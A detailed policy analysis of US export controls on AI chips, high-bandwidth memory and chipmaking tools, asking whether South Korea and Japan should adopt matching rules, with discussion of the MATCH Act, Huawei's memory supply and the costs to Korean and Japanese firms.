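# Should South Korea and Japan fully join US export controls on chips and high-bandwidth memory to China?

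## What Washington asks, and what Japanese and Korean law already restricts

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted what China can buy to build artificial intelligence. The first rules covered AI processors and the machines that make them, and in December 2024 Washington added the high-bandwidth memory used with those processors. American companies supply only part of this equipment. Two of the three firms that dominate AI memory are South Korean, and Japanese and Dutch firms build chipmaking machines that China cannot easily replace. Washington therefore wants Seoul and Tokyo to write similar limits into their own laws, and Congress is considering a bill, the MATCH Act, that would apply American rules to their companies if they decline. How much would change if they agreed depends on what the law already restricts, which differs sharply between memory and machines.

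### Memory, machines and the gap in American control

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits right beside an AI processor and supplies it with data at very high speed. With slower memory, a processor that costs tens of thousands of dollars spends much of its time idle, waiting for data. According to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, all advanced AI chips now use HBM in this way. The study cites an estimate by the industry analyst Dylan Patel that HBM accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the HBM market.

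Chipmaking tools are the machines that print, etch, coat, clean and inspect chips. The big American suppliers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and the best-known Japanese one is Tokyo Electron. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. South Korea has smaller toolmakers, such as SEMES. Some tools matter for HBM in particular, above all those that make through-silicon vias, the vertical connections through the stacked memory chips.

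A tool also needs servicing, which includes repair, spare parts, software updates and support from engineers. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes ASML and Tokyo Electron staff who work full time inside customers' plants, and reports that some experts think China's most advanced tools would stop working within a year without them. Nobody has tested that forecast, but it explains why servicing has become central to the American request.

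If Washington restricts only American firms, Chinese buyers can turn to Japanese, Dutch or Korean ones. An American official told Reuters in 2022 that unilateral controls would lose their effect over time unless other countries joined. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that she had to make sure "China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans". The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international forum for controlling dual-use goods, is of little help. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a comparison of export control laws from early 2025, notes that it adds items only by consensus. Russia is a member, adding an item can take three years, and the founding document rules out controls against any single state. Washington must therefore either persuade allies to adopt their own controls or extend American law to cover their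 companies.

### The December 2024 rules

On 2 December 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US controls on civilian goods with military uses, used both routes.

The rules began with HBM. A seller now needs an American licence to supply advanced HBM to any customer in China, or to a company anywhere in the world with its headquarters in China. Officials review applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning that they start from a refusal. Huawei cannot lawfully buy the memory in Shenzhen, nor through a subsidiary in Vietnam. What counts as advanced depends on a measure that the rules introduced:

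memory bandwidth density = bandwidth (GB per second) ÷ area of the package or stack (mm²)

The control covers memory stacks with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per mm². A licence exception lets makers sell stacks below 3.3 GB/s per mm² to China on strict conditions, so the near-total ban starts in practice at 3.3, the threshold CSIS gives. HBM3, a generation now several years old, is well above that. Each stack has 1,024 data lines running at 6.4 gigabits per second, or about 819 GB/s in total. On a footprint of roughly 120 mm², that is about 6.8 GB/s per mm², and the stack would have to cover nearly 250 mm² to fall below 3.3. HBM2, which dates from 2016, delivers 256 GB/s over some 92 mm², or about 2.8 GB/s per mm². It therefore qualifies for the exception, and officials told CSIS that they meant to leave it on sale. The maker must sell it directly to the end user, who may not put it into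 AI chips.

These controls matter mainly because they bind Samsung and SK hynix as well as Micron. Export law normally covers goods that leave a country's own territory, and the two Korean firms ship from Korea. Washington reaches them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. Both firms use American machines to make all their chips, including HBM, so their HBM counts as a product of American technology. Selling it to China requires a licence from Washington even if no American company is involved in the sale. The first Trump administration used the same rule in 2020 to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei.

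The rules for tools have two tiers. Machines that are useful only for advanced chips need a licence to go anywhere in China, and the December package added several of these, including advanced equipment for making through-silicon vias. A much longer list covers machines that can make both old and new generations of chip, which are restricted only when they go to particular factories or for particular uses. The package also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, the American register of restricted foreign bodies. Exports to them need a licence, which officials usually refuse.

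The foreign direct product rule goes further for chipmaking tools than for memory. A foreign machine can fall under American law if it contains a single chip made with American equipment, which CSIS says could conceivably cover every chipmaking tool in the world. An exporter who finds a chip inside a machine must treat it as a warning sign and determine whether the rule applies before shipping.

This part of the package exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had both adopted their own controls in 2023. Washington wanted to reward them and give other countries a reason to follow. Tools exported from a country with equivalent controls are exempt, and an annex names 33 countries to which certain licence requirements do not apply. The exemption depends on where the machine ships from, so Tokyo Electron's exports from Japan fall under Japanese law, while its exports from a third country without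 equivalent controls fall under American law. Calling Japan's controls "equivalent" was generous, because the regulation defines the term as the same items under the same licensing policy, and Reuters had reported in July 2023 that Tokyo would not apply a presumption of denial.

South Korea is missing from the annex, as are Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel. A Korean toolmaker therefore needs American permission to ship covered machines, even from Korea. Officials told CSIS that this gave Seoul an incentive to join the arrangement with Tokyo and The Hague. CSIS thought Seoul might instead be content to leave the restrictions to American law, because Beijing would then have less reason to blame South Korea.

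### How the request grew

Washington sought cooperation from Japan and the Netherlands soon after imposing its first controls in October 2022, and the three governments had reportedly struck a deal by early 2023. The two allies announced their plans that March. Japan's licence requirement for 23 types of chipmaking tool took effect in July under a 1949 foreign trade law, and the Dutch measure followed in September. Chinese factories bought more tools before the rules took effect. A Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking tools in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and that most came from the Netherlands and Japan. Tokyo expanded its list in 2024 to include quantum computers and technology for the newest transistor design, among other items.

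In 2024 American officials also asked South Korea to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment and technology. That September Alan Estevez, who then headed export controls at the Commerce Department, publicly urged South Korea to keep its HBM for itself and its allies. South Korea did not legislate, but less than three months later the United States used its own law, through the December rules, to impose much of what Estevez had asked for.

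### Four points of alignment

Full alignment means matching American controls on HBM, tools, named Chinese buyers and uses, and servicing. These require different kinds of law. HBM and tools can go on a list, so that the control depends on what the item is. Restricting named buyers and uses requires end-user controls, which depend on who receives an item, and end-use controls, which depend on what the buyer will do with it. Servicing needs a rule about what engineers may do, even when they carry no listed item across a border. The table shows the position in early 2025, the date of the CSIS comparison.

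| Point | United States | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | Licence for all of China and for Chinese-headquartered firms elsewhere, with a presumption of denial; looser terms for HBM2 | No China-wide control on advanced chips | No equivalent control; American law applies to Korean exports |
| Tools | China-wide list, plus a longer list for particular factories; both reach foreign-made machines | Licence for 23 types since July 2023; no reported presumption of denial; no reach beyond Japan | Power to list tools, but no equivalent controls; American law applies to Korean exports |
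| Named buyers and uses | Entity List; licence for items that support advanced chip production in China | End-user list only for weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses; end-use rules similarly narrow | Narrower powers than the Entity List; no public listing of Chinese AI or chip firms; end-use rules for weapons and military uses |
| Servicing | Americans need a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even with wholly foreign equipment | Controls on services only for weapons of mass destruction | Same limit, though a separate law has blocked some technology transfers |

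On HBM, then, Seoul relies on American law. The nearest Korean measure is the industrial technology act behind the table's last entry, which the government has used many times to stop firms from transferring technology to mainland China when a transfer would harm Korean competitiveness. The act protects knowledge of how to make HBM but does not restrict sales of finished stacks. A Korean HBM control would forbid few sales that American law permits, but it would give Korean customs officers and prosecutors their own duty to enforce the restriction, and Beijing would see the restriction as Seoul's decision.

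The wider gaps are in the last two rows, where Japan is nearly as far from the American position as South Korea is. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the deal with Tokyo and The Hague included no limits on what Japanese and Dutch citizens do to support advanced chip production in China, no counterpart to the Entity List, and no controls aimed at China's own toolmakers. He concluded that Japanese and Dutch firms could keep selling goods and services that their American competitors could not.

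Both governments could close these gaps for listed items under existing law. Japan acted under a law more than seventy years old, and CSIS finds that all the allies it surveyed have the power to list advanced chips and tools. It concludes that legal authority alone cannot explain the difference in controls, and that willingness and the capacity to enforce also matter. Servicing is harder to restrict under existing law. Washington had no obvious power over engineers who support ordinary chip production, so in 2022 it declared that such work could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Allied governments do not read their own laws that way, so they would have to reinterpret them or pass new ones.

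Companies can also get around a control list that doesn't apply outside the country by producing abroad. In 2019 Japan tightened licensing for exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. A World Bank analysis cited by CSIS found that Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals in subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal.

All these texts establish duties, but they reveal little about enforcement. The American bureau has a few hundred staff to oversee trillions of dollars of exports. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei, the contract chipmaker SMIC and the storage-memory maker YMTC had kept buying American equipment through shell companies and partner firms that deceived the sellers. If companies can evade the strictest of the three systems to that degree, the effect of a new statute in Seoul or Tokyo would depend largely on the inspectors enforcing it.

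### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act would put a deadline on the American request. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington State Republican, introduced it on 2 April 2026, and senators from both parties introduced a Senate version on 13 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to the American Institute of Physics tracker *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The two main texts are the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the version before the House committee.

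Under both texts, officials first list the tools that China and other "countries of concern" cannot yet make in volume and to the market leader's standard. In the Senate bill, that list must include all immersion lithography machines, which are a step below ASML's most advanced models, and the tools for etching and filling through-silicon vias. Officials also list key Chinese plants. The Senate bill names SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, YMTC and CXMT, China's main maker of working memory, and also covers every Chinese toolmaker. American diplomats then ask each allied country that makes the listed tools to control their export to the whole of China, refuse to send the listed plants nearly anything containing American technology, and require licences for servicing there. Neither text names Japan or South Korea. Japan obviously qualifies as a supplier, and South Korea very probably does.

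Reports of the deadline vary because the Senate and House bills set different ones. The U.S. Senate bill gives allies 150 days from enactment, with one possible extension of up to 90. The U.S. House of Representatives text gives them 240 days, with an extension of up to 60. If an ally has not matched the controls by then, the Commerce Department must impose them directly on that country's exports, for instance by restricting the American components inside its machines. The House text also mentions removing existing licence exemptions for allies, so Japan could lose the exemption it won in December 2024. Commerce would write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers to explain the penalties. It could lift the American controls once the ally adopted its own, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its controls. The House version expires after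 five years, while the Senate bill has no end date.

The Senate bill is harsher on servicing because it sets a policy of refusing licences. The House text requires a licence but doesn't state such a policy in its main provisions. Both exempt exports to existing plants in China that foreign companies own and operate, which should cover the Samsung and SK hynix plants. But the clause mentions only "exports". Nam (2026) noted in the Korea Times article *Jensen Huang's potential exit casts shadow over Korea's AI road map* that this leaves it unclear whether repairs and software updates at those plants would also be exempt.

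Neither version of the bill mentions HBM. The ban on supplying listed plants is broad enough to cover Korean HBM shipped to a Huawei factory, but neither version requires South Korea to control HBM exports to all of China. The bill would force a decision on tools, buyers and servicing, and leave HBM to the existing US rule and to diplomacy.

The MATCH Act's sponsors make two main arguments. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the Republican Pete Ricketts calls present controls "a patchwork of entity-based restrictions that Beijing easily bypasses using front companies". A China-wide ban would address this by covering front companies in China too. He also complains that American limits are stricter than those of allies, which "puts American companies last". The first argument holds whether or not American firms lose sales, but the second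 is about market share and carries less weight in Tokyo, because Japanese toolmakers would lose the business in question. Ricketts's Democratic co-sponsor Andy Kim stresses diplomacy, and the Senate text calls a negotiated agreement the best path.

Some who share the bill's aim doubt that a new statute is necessary. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, argues that existing American rules already offer a way to address allied servicing. The House text lends this some support, because one method it suggests to Commerce is to clarify an existing ban on dealing in goods after an export violation. The Dutch government rejects the bill outright. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that "the Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it", according to *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control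 bill* (2026), a report from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

By November 2026 the measure had become part of the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a set of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which drew partly on Bloomberg, described Scott's approval as the last one needed. It also reported that negotiators had settled on a 150-day deadline and softened the servicing clause, so that firms such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools instead of facing a ban. Within days, however, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego said that the proposal was too broad and might slip into 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s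 *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). If the bill became law at the end of December, a 150-day deadline would fall at the end of May 2027, and a 240-day one in late August.

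## Whether Korean memory and foreign tools reach China's AI chip makers

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has obtained very large quantities of South Korean HBM. Most of the HBM researchers have traced arrived before the December 2024 rules took effect, so a new South Korean law could not get it back. Foreign chipmaking tools mostly reach China through sales that are legal for the seller, and Japan could stop those sales with new laws. Smuggled memory is a third channel, probably smaller than the other two and much harder to measure.

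### Memory bought before the ban

The most direct evidence comes from taking Huawei's processors apart. TechInsights (2025), a Canadian firm that dismantles chips to identify their parts, announced in August 2025 that it had analysed the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of that year. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported the results in October. In several samples, TSMC had made the dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing), and the memory was an older type of HBM. GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’*, a summary of the same findings, identifies the memory as HBM2E from both Samsung and SK hynix.

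HBM2E is the generation before HBM3, and both firms were making it years before the ban, so Huawei could have built these chips entirely from old stock. A teardown shows who made a part, but not who sold it or when. SK hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. If that is true, its memory probably reached Huawei through intermediaries.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by Dylan Patel's research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that China bought 13 million HBM stacks. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million between the announcement of the controls on 2 December 2024 and the compliance deadline on 31 December. A 910C carries eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips. According to the paper, Samsung sold to Chinese customers who passed the memory on to Huawei. The HBM rule did not yet forbid such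 sales, but Washington had restricted supplies to Huawei since 2020, so the resale may have been unlawful even where the original sale was not.

The research group Epoch AI has estimated how many stacks Huawei had left at the start of 2026. The estimate starts from the same total of 13 million, so it does not independently confirm that figure. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.6 million, allowing for one package in five failing during assembly. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use them up during 2026.

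Huawei probably cannot replace them lawfully. Patel and colleagues describe the December 2024 rule as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E, but its bandwidth-density threshold appears to cover HBM2E too. An HBM2E stack delivers roughly 410 to 460 GB/s on a footprint of about 110 mm², or around 4 GB/s per mm². That is about twice the control threshold and above the licence exception's limit of 3.3.

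### Memory that still gets through

Some HBM kept arriving after the ban. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reported on this trade in 2025, and Patel and colleagues later alleged that CoAsia Electronics and Faraday had supplied HBM attached to non-working chips. By September 2025 they believed the supply had stopped, because the companies' revenues had returned to normal. Epoch AI uses the same revenue figures to estimate smuggling, counting revenue above the usual level as HBM sales and converting it into memory at $15 per gigabyte. Revenue can rise for other reasons, and Epoch AI calls the result "highly speculative".

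In November 2026 The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* described a similar route still in use. American rules ban the export of HBM on its own, but when it is packaged with a processor, the restrictions depend on the processor. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), an account of the report for The Next Web, says that packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia combine Samsung and SK hynix memory with processors too weak to be restricted, and that these packages then go to China. Both memory makers told The Information that they comply with export rules.

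The Information spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and others familiar with the company's supply chain, and their accounts also support the broader point that Huawei is short of memory. Huawei has reportedly told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK hynix HBM, and asked some of them to find the memory themselves. It probably wouldn't need to do that if its supply were secure. But TechRadar objects in *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* that The Information's report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. The smuggling route may well exist, but nobody has shown how much memory passes through it.

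A Shenzhen broker told The Information that a unit of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, cost several hundred dollars in China a year ago and now costs about $4,000. For a 24-gigabyte stack, that is about $167 per gigabyte, eleven times the price Epoch AI assumes. The two figures are not directly comparable because the broker's price includes the smugglers' margins. But if exporters' prices also rose, even by a smaller proportion, the same revenue would represent much less memory, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate would be too high. Global demand has also raised HBM prices, but an increase this steep suggests the ban makes the memory hard to get.

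If South Korea copied the American HBM rule word for word, its law would have the same gap. A Korean law would help most by giving Korean officials a reason to inspect packages assembled in South Korea. It could also classify packages by both their memory and their processor.

Washington has since tightened its rules for firms that package advanced logic chips. Chip factories and outside packaging firms already had to presume that certain of these chips were restricted AI processors unless they could show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that a rule in force since 19 November 2026 leaves them fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer lacks American approval, and that the options now depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*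 (이, 2026), an article in the South Korean trade daily ETNews, says the rule aims to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through shell companies in third countries, and warns that it could hurt Samsung's contract chipmaking business and Korean packaging firms. The rule may make those firms more careful about unfamiliar customers, but it affects the reported HBM route only indirectly because it concerns logic chips.

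### Tools sold lawfully to restricted buyers

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, a bipartisan investigation published by the House Select Committee on the CCP in October 2025, uses sales data obtained from Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron, which supply 80–85% of the world market for chipmaking tools. Chinese customers spent $38 billion on the five companies' tools and services in fiscal 2024, 66% more than in 2022. China accounted for 39% of the companies' combined revenue, and as much as 44% of Tokyo Electron's, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

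The committee then separated out sales to "restricted" buyers, meaning companies on the Entity List, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies or a Treasury list that limits investment. In 2024 the three American firms together sold $786 million of equipment to companies then on one of these lists. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. Since 2022 the American total had fallen by 56%, while the combined Japanese and Dutch total had more than tripled. The committee did not look for illegal conduct and accused no company of it. In most cases American law did not require Tokyo Electron or ASML to seek permission.

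These figures support the American complaint that allied companies keep supplying buyers that American ones must refuse. They also show a weakness in controls based on named buyers. The $1.23 billion was 21.3% of Tokyo Electron's Chinese revenue, but 51.3%, or about $3 billion, came from companies that Washington had listed by February 2025. If Japan had copied the lists in force in 2024, it would have missed more than half of those sales. American controls had the same weakness. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to buyers already on a list fell by $900 million, while its sales to companies listed later rose by $2 billion.

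Washington does not apply its own lists strictly either. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates, and officials approved 110 and refused 22. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one, but it suspended that rule in November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. If Japan matched current American practice, it would still allow many sales.

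Sales totals do not show which machines make AI chips, because the same buyers also make ordinary chips. The link is clearer for HBM. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT can still buy leading equipment for through-silicon vias from Japanese suppliers. Epoch AI's survey of stacking tools partly supports this. It finds that American controls cover Lam's machines for etching the vias but not Tokyo Electron's, though they do cover the tools that fill the vias with metal. Japan could close this gap in etching tools. But the survey also finds that the United States does not control most machines for cutting, aligning and bonding the layers, and Japan's DISCO is a major supplier of several of them. These machines would stay on sale if Japan only matched the current American list.

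### Plants that already have their tools

Export bans affect future purchases, but Chinese companies already own many chipmaking tools. Patel and colleagues say that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be added to the Entity List, though it wasn't. They also say that Japan and the Netherlands often adopt new American controls six months late or never, which gives Chinese buyers time to place rush orders. Foreign governments can influence machines that are already installed mainly by restricting servicing. Parts wear out and settings drift, and if nobody corrects them, the yield (the share of usable chips) falls. The House Select Committee on the CCP argues that a factory cut off from its toolmakers cannot keep its production lines commercially competitive.

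The committee's detailed evidence on servicing concerns ASML. In 2023 and 2024 the company applied for US licences to send items to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers linked to Huawei, and named its own Chinese repair subsidiaries on the applications. US officials had not approved any of the applications the committee reviewed. But ASML can ship most items from the Netherlands without US permission, so the applications are weak evidence of how much servicing the two chipmakers received. Comparable evidence for Tokyo Electron is missing, and the effect of a Japanese servicing rule can only be inferred.

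A servicing ban would probably hurt memory makers sooner than SMIC, which makes Huawei's processor dies. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 of the 45,000 advanced wafers a month that SMIC could process by the end of 2025. SMIC could therefore lose some yield and still supply Huawei, while the memory maker CXMT has no spare HBM capacity.

### Would full alignment slow China's AI?

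The argument that HBM limits Huawei rests on that imbalance. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910C chips in 2026 if it had enough HBM, but only about 300,000 with Chinese HBM. They also noted that Beijing had asked Washington in trade talks to relax its HBM controls, but had not asked for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

Huawei has since found a partial way around the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that it will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, half of them a model that probably uses a slower, cheaper type of memory called LPDDR. Patel and colleagues had considered such memory unsuitable for leading AI models. Huawei reserves it for the part of running a model that needs less bandwidth, the initial processing of a user's request. Epoch AI's median estimates divide the year's output by the source of the memory:

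| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 | What alignment could change |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign HBM stockpiled by the end of 2024 | 280,000 | Nothing |
| HBM smuggled in 2025 | 150,000 | Nothing now |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | Korean enforcement could reduce later flows |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 | Limits on tools and servicing could slow its growth |
| LPDDR, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | The same limits, if they covered CXMT's ordinary memory lines |

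On these figures, smuggled HBM supports about 15% of the chips and Chinese-made memory about two-thirds. The stockpile will soon run out, so from 2027 Huawei's output will depend mainly on memory from CXMT. Japan's decision on whether to restrict tools and servicing will then matter more than a Korean ban on exports of finished HBM to China, which American law already prohibits.

CXMT's progress is hard to judge. Zuhair, in *China’s CXMT Ships Out HBM3 Samples to Huawei*, reports that it has delivered HBM3 samples and plans HBM3E by 2027. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis figures in which CXMT's HBM capacity grows from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimates that Chinese firms could supply enough HBM for 600,000 AI chips in 2026, more than twice Epoch AI's figure for Huawei, though other chip designers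 would take some of that HBM. It gives the supply as 7 million "dies", but the calculation works only if these are complete stacks. However, *Kína trükkös módszerrel kerüli meg a HBM-tilalmat* (2026), from the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, puts CXMT's HBM3E yield at only 20–30%, without naming a source for the figure. Sohail (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions*, also reports that CXMT is turning to custom three-dimensional DRAM because the controls deny it HBM tools.

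That last report would support critics who argue that controls speed up China's self-reliance by giving Chinese suppliers a captive market. The House Select Committee on the CCP estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of the Chinese market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023. Epoch AI reports that Naura, one of the largest, unveiled a machine for bonding chip layers in March 2026. It also says that controls push Chinese AI developers onto Huawei's chips, whose software improves as more developers use it. The committee replies that Beijing set its targets for domestic tools in 2015, long before the broad controls, and that Chinese toolmakers may already have as much state money as they can absorb.

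The market figures cannot settle this question because they end in 2023, when Japan's controls began, and because Chinese purchases of foreign tools were also growing. The evidence on HBM favours the controls, at least for some years. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output of computing power from chips using Chinese HBM to stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, even with CXMT's planned expansion. It also expects the HBM shortage to ease by then, making Huawei's weak processors the larger problem. Allied limits on memory-making tools would therefore have the most effect if they came soon.

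Slowing Huawei would not necessarily slow frontier AI in China, because leading Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, a practice that the November 2026 rule mainly targets, according to BIS (2026).

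By December 2025 the Trump administration had again authorised licensed sales of Nvidia chips to China, according to *South Korea and the HBM Bottleneck*, a student policy brief by Li, Anderson and colleagues. Approval may not lead to deliveries. According to a Wccftech headline, Nvidia expected no revenue from China even though its H200 chip had clearance. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that performs calculations as fast as the H200. Fewer than 230,000 H200s would provide more computing power than all the Ascend chips that Epoch AI attributes to smuggled HBM. Each H200 would also bring advanced HBM, much of it probably Korean, into China with American permission. Washington could undo most of what stricter enforcement in Seoul might achieve if it allowed sales on that scale.

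## What company accounts show about the cost of joining

Full alignment would cost South Korea's memory makers very little in HBM sales, because American law has already stopped most of that trade. They have far more at stake in the ordinary memory they sell to China and in the plants they run there. Japanese toolmakers would lose sales more directly, since alignment would forbid business that Japanese law now allows. The losses are hard to measure because companies report sales by region and product but do not separate restricted sales from unrestricted ones.

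### HBM and ordinary memory

China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half of 2024, according to a Reuters source cited in *US ups pressure on South Korea to join China chip curbs* (Jo, 2024), though Samsung did not confirm the figure. Jo also quotes an industry official who said both Korean firms could lose their Chinese HBM sales without much effect on total revenue, which is plausible if HBM was still a small part of their business.

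Sales growth outside China could by now have made up for a loss of that size. AMRO, a research office that serves East and Southeast Asian governments, estimates in *Tariffs, Tech Controls, and Techno-nationalism* (2026) that HBM demand grows by 40–50% a year. If Samsung lost 30% of its HBM sales at once, the remaining 70% would have to grow by 43% to replace them. That would take about a year at that pace, and the American ban is now two years old. SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last until at least 2030, according to a headline in TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026). The adjustment was probably harder than this calculation suggests, because Chinese customers mainly bought HBM2 and HBM2E, and Samsung could not simply sell those older stacks to buyers who wanted HBM3E.

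Ordinary memory is a much bigger business than high-bandwidth memory. China and Hong Kong have taken about 60% of South Korea's chip exports over the past decade, according to AMRO. South Korea's chip exports totaled $173.4 billion in 2025, nearly a quarter of all its exports. If the ten-year share held that year, about $104 billion of those chips went to China and Hong Kong. In the first half of 2024, Samsung reported sales of 32.3 trillion won ($24.1 billion) in China, and SK hynix reported 8.6 trillion won, more than double its figure a year earlier.

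Kim Yang-paeng, a researcher at the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade, argued in Jo's article that this reliance prevents South Korea from aligning completely. But most of the trade could continue under alignment, which would restrict HBM and sales to named buyers such as Huawei. Samsung could still sell ordinary memory to most Chinese makers of phones and laptops. The $104 billion therefore measures what Beijing could threaten in retaliation, but is a poor guide to what a Korean export law would forbid.

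### Plants that run on yearly permission

Samsung and SK hynix also make a large part of their memory in China. According to AMRO, which draws on industry reports, SK hynix makes 35–40% of its DRAM in Wuxi and 35–37% of its NAND in Dalian. Samsung makes 30–40% of its NAND in Xi'an. The companies could not quickly replace this output, since a modern memory or logic plant costs $15–25 billion.

These plants rely mainly on American machines. The US controls cover tools for making DRAM with a half-pitch (half the distance between repeated features) of 18 nanometres or less, and NAND with more than 128 layers of memory cells. The US government at first waived the controls for foreign-owned plants. In 2023 it expanded the two companies' validated end-user status, which let them bring in American tools indefinitely without separate licences.

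The Commerce Department called that status a "Biden-era loophole" and withdrew it at the end of 2025. The annual licences that replaced it allow certain equipment up to a fixed quantity, but nothing for newer technology or more capacity (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*). SK hynix received approval for 2026 and was still negotiating its 2027 permit in November.

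A yearly licence lets a plant keep running but makes long-term investment risky, because a company that spends billions on a production line cannot know whether it will be able to equip the line two years later. AMRO adds that compliance has forced firms to set up separate supply chains, engineering teams and computer systems. South Korea already bears these costs without having joined the US controls. A Korean export law would not remove them unless Seoul obtained better licence terms in exchange.

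### The empty cleanroom in Dalian

SK hynix tried to get better terms for itself but failed in late 2026. The company had agreed to buy Intel's Dalian factory in 2020 for $9 billion and took control shortly before the American tool controls began. In 2023 it built another cleanroom there, a dust-free hall for chipmaking machines, but never equipped it. It now wanted American tools to fill the space. The revenue would help Solidigm, its American storage subsidiary, build two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, for about $45 billion. Chen (2026), in *SK Hynix's Solidigm ties US$45B US NAND fab to Washington nod*, reported the link between the two projects on 28 October.

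Solidigm's executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times starting in late August, according to a Reuters report reprinted by AsiaOne, *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attended an early meeting, where officials seemed eager to secure the American plants. The company redrafted its licence applications several times with the department's help. It also needed the Treasury to waive limits on outbound investment, and the Treasury decided to wait for Commerce.

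The dispute was about what counts as expansion. SK hynix argued that it would only be putting machines into an existing room. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, said in late October that the United States did not want to send more American tools to China to upgrade plants or expand their capacity. His reading is more natural, since an empty room produces no chips and the company wanted the machines to raise output. Yet by early November the department had not formally refused the licence. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, thought only the White House could settle the matter.

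New York officials learned on 3 December that Solidigm was withdrawing. Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reported the next day that Washington had still not granted the additional licences. A spokesperson for New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, blamed the Trump administration, but one of Reuters' sources said that a weaker NAND market had also contributed. NAND prices fell across all product lines in November, and the research firm TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027.

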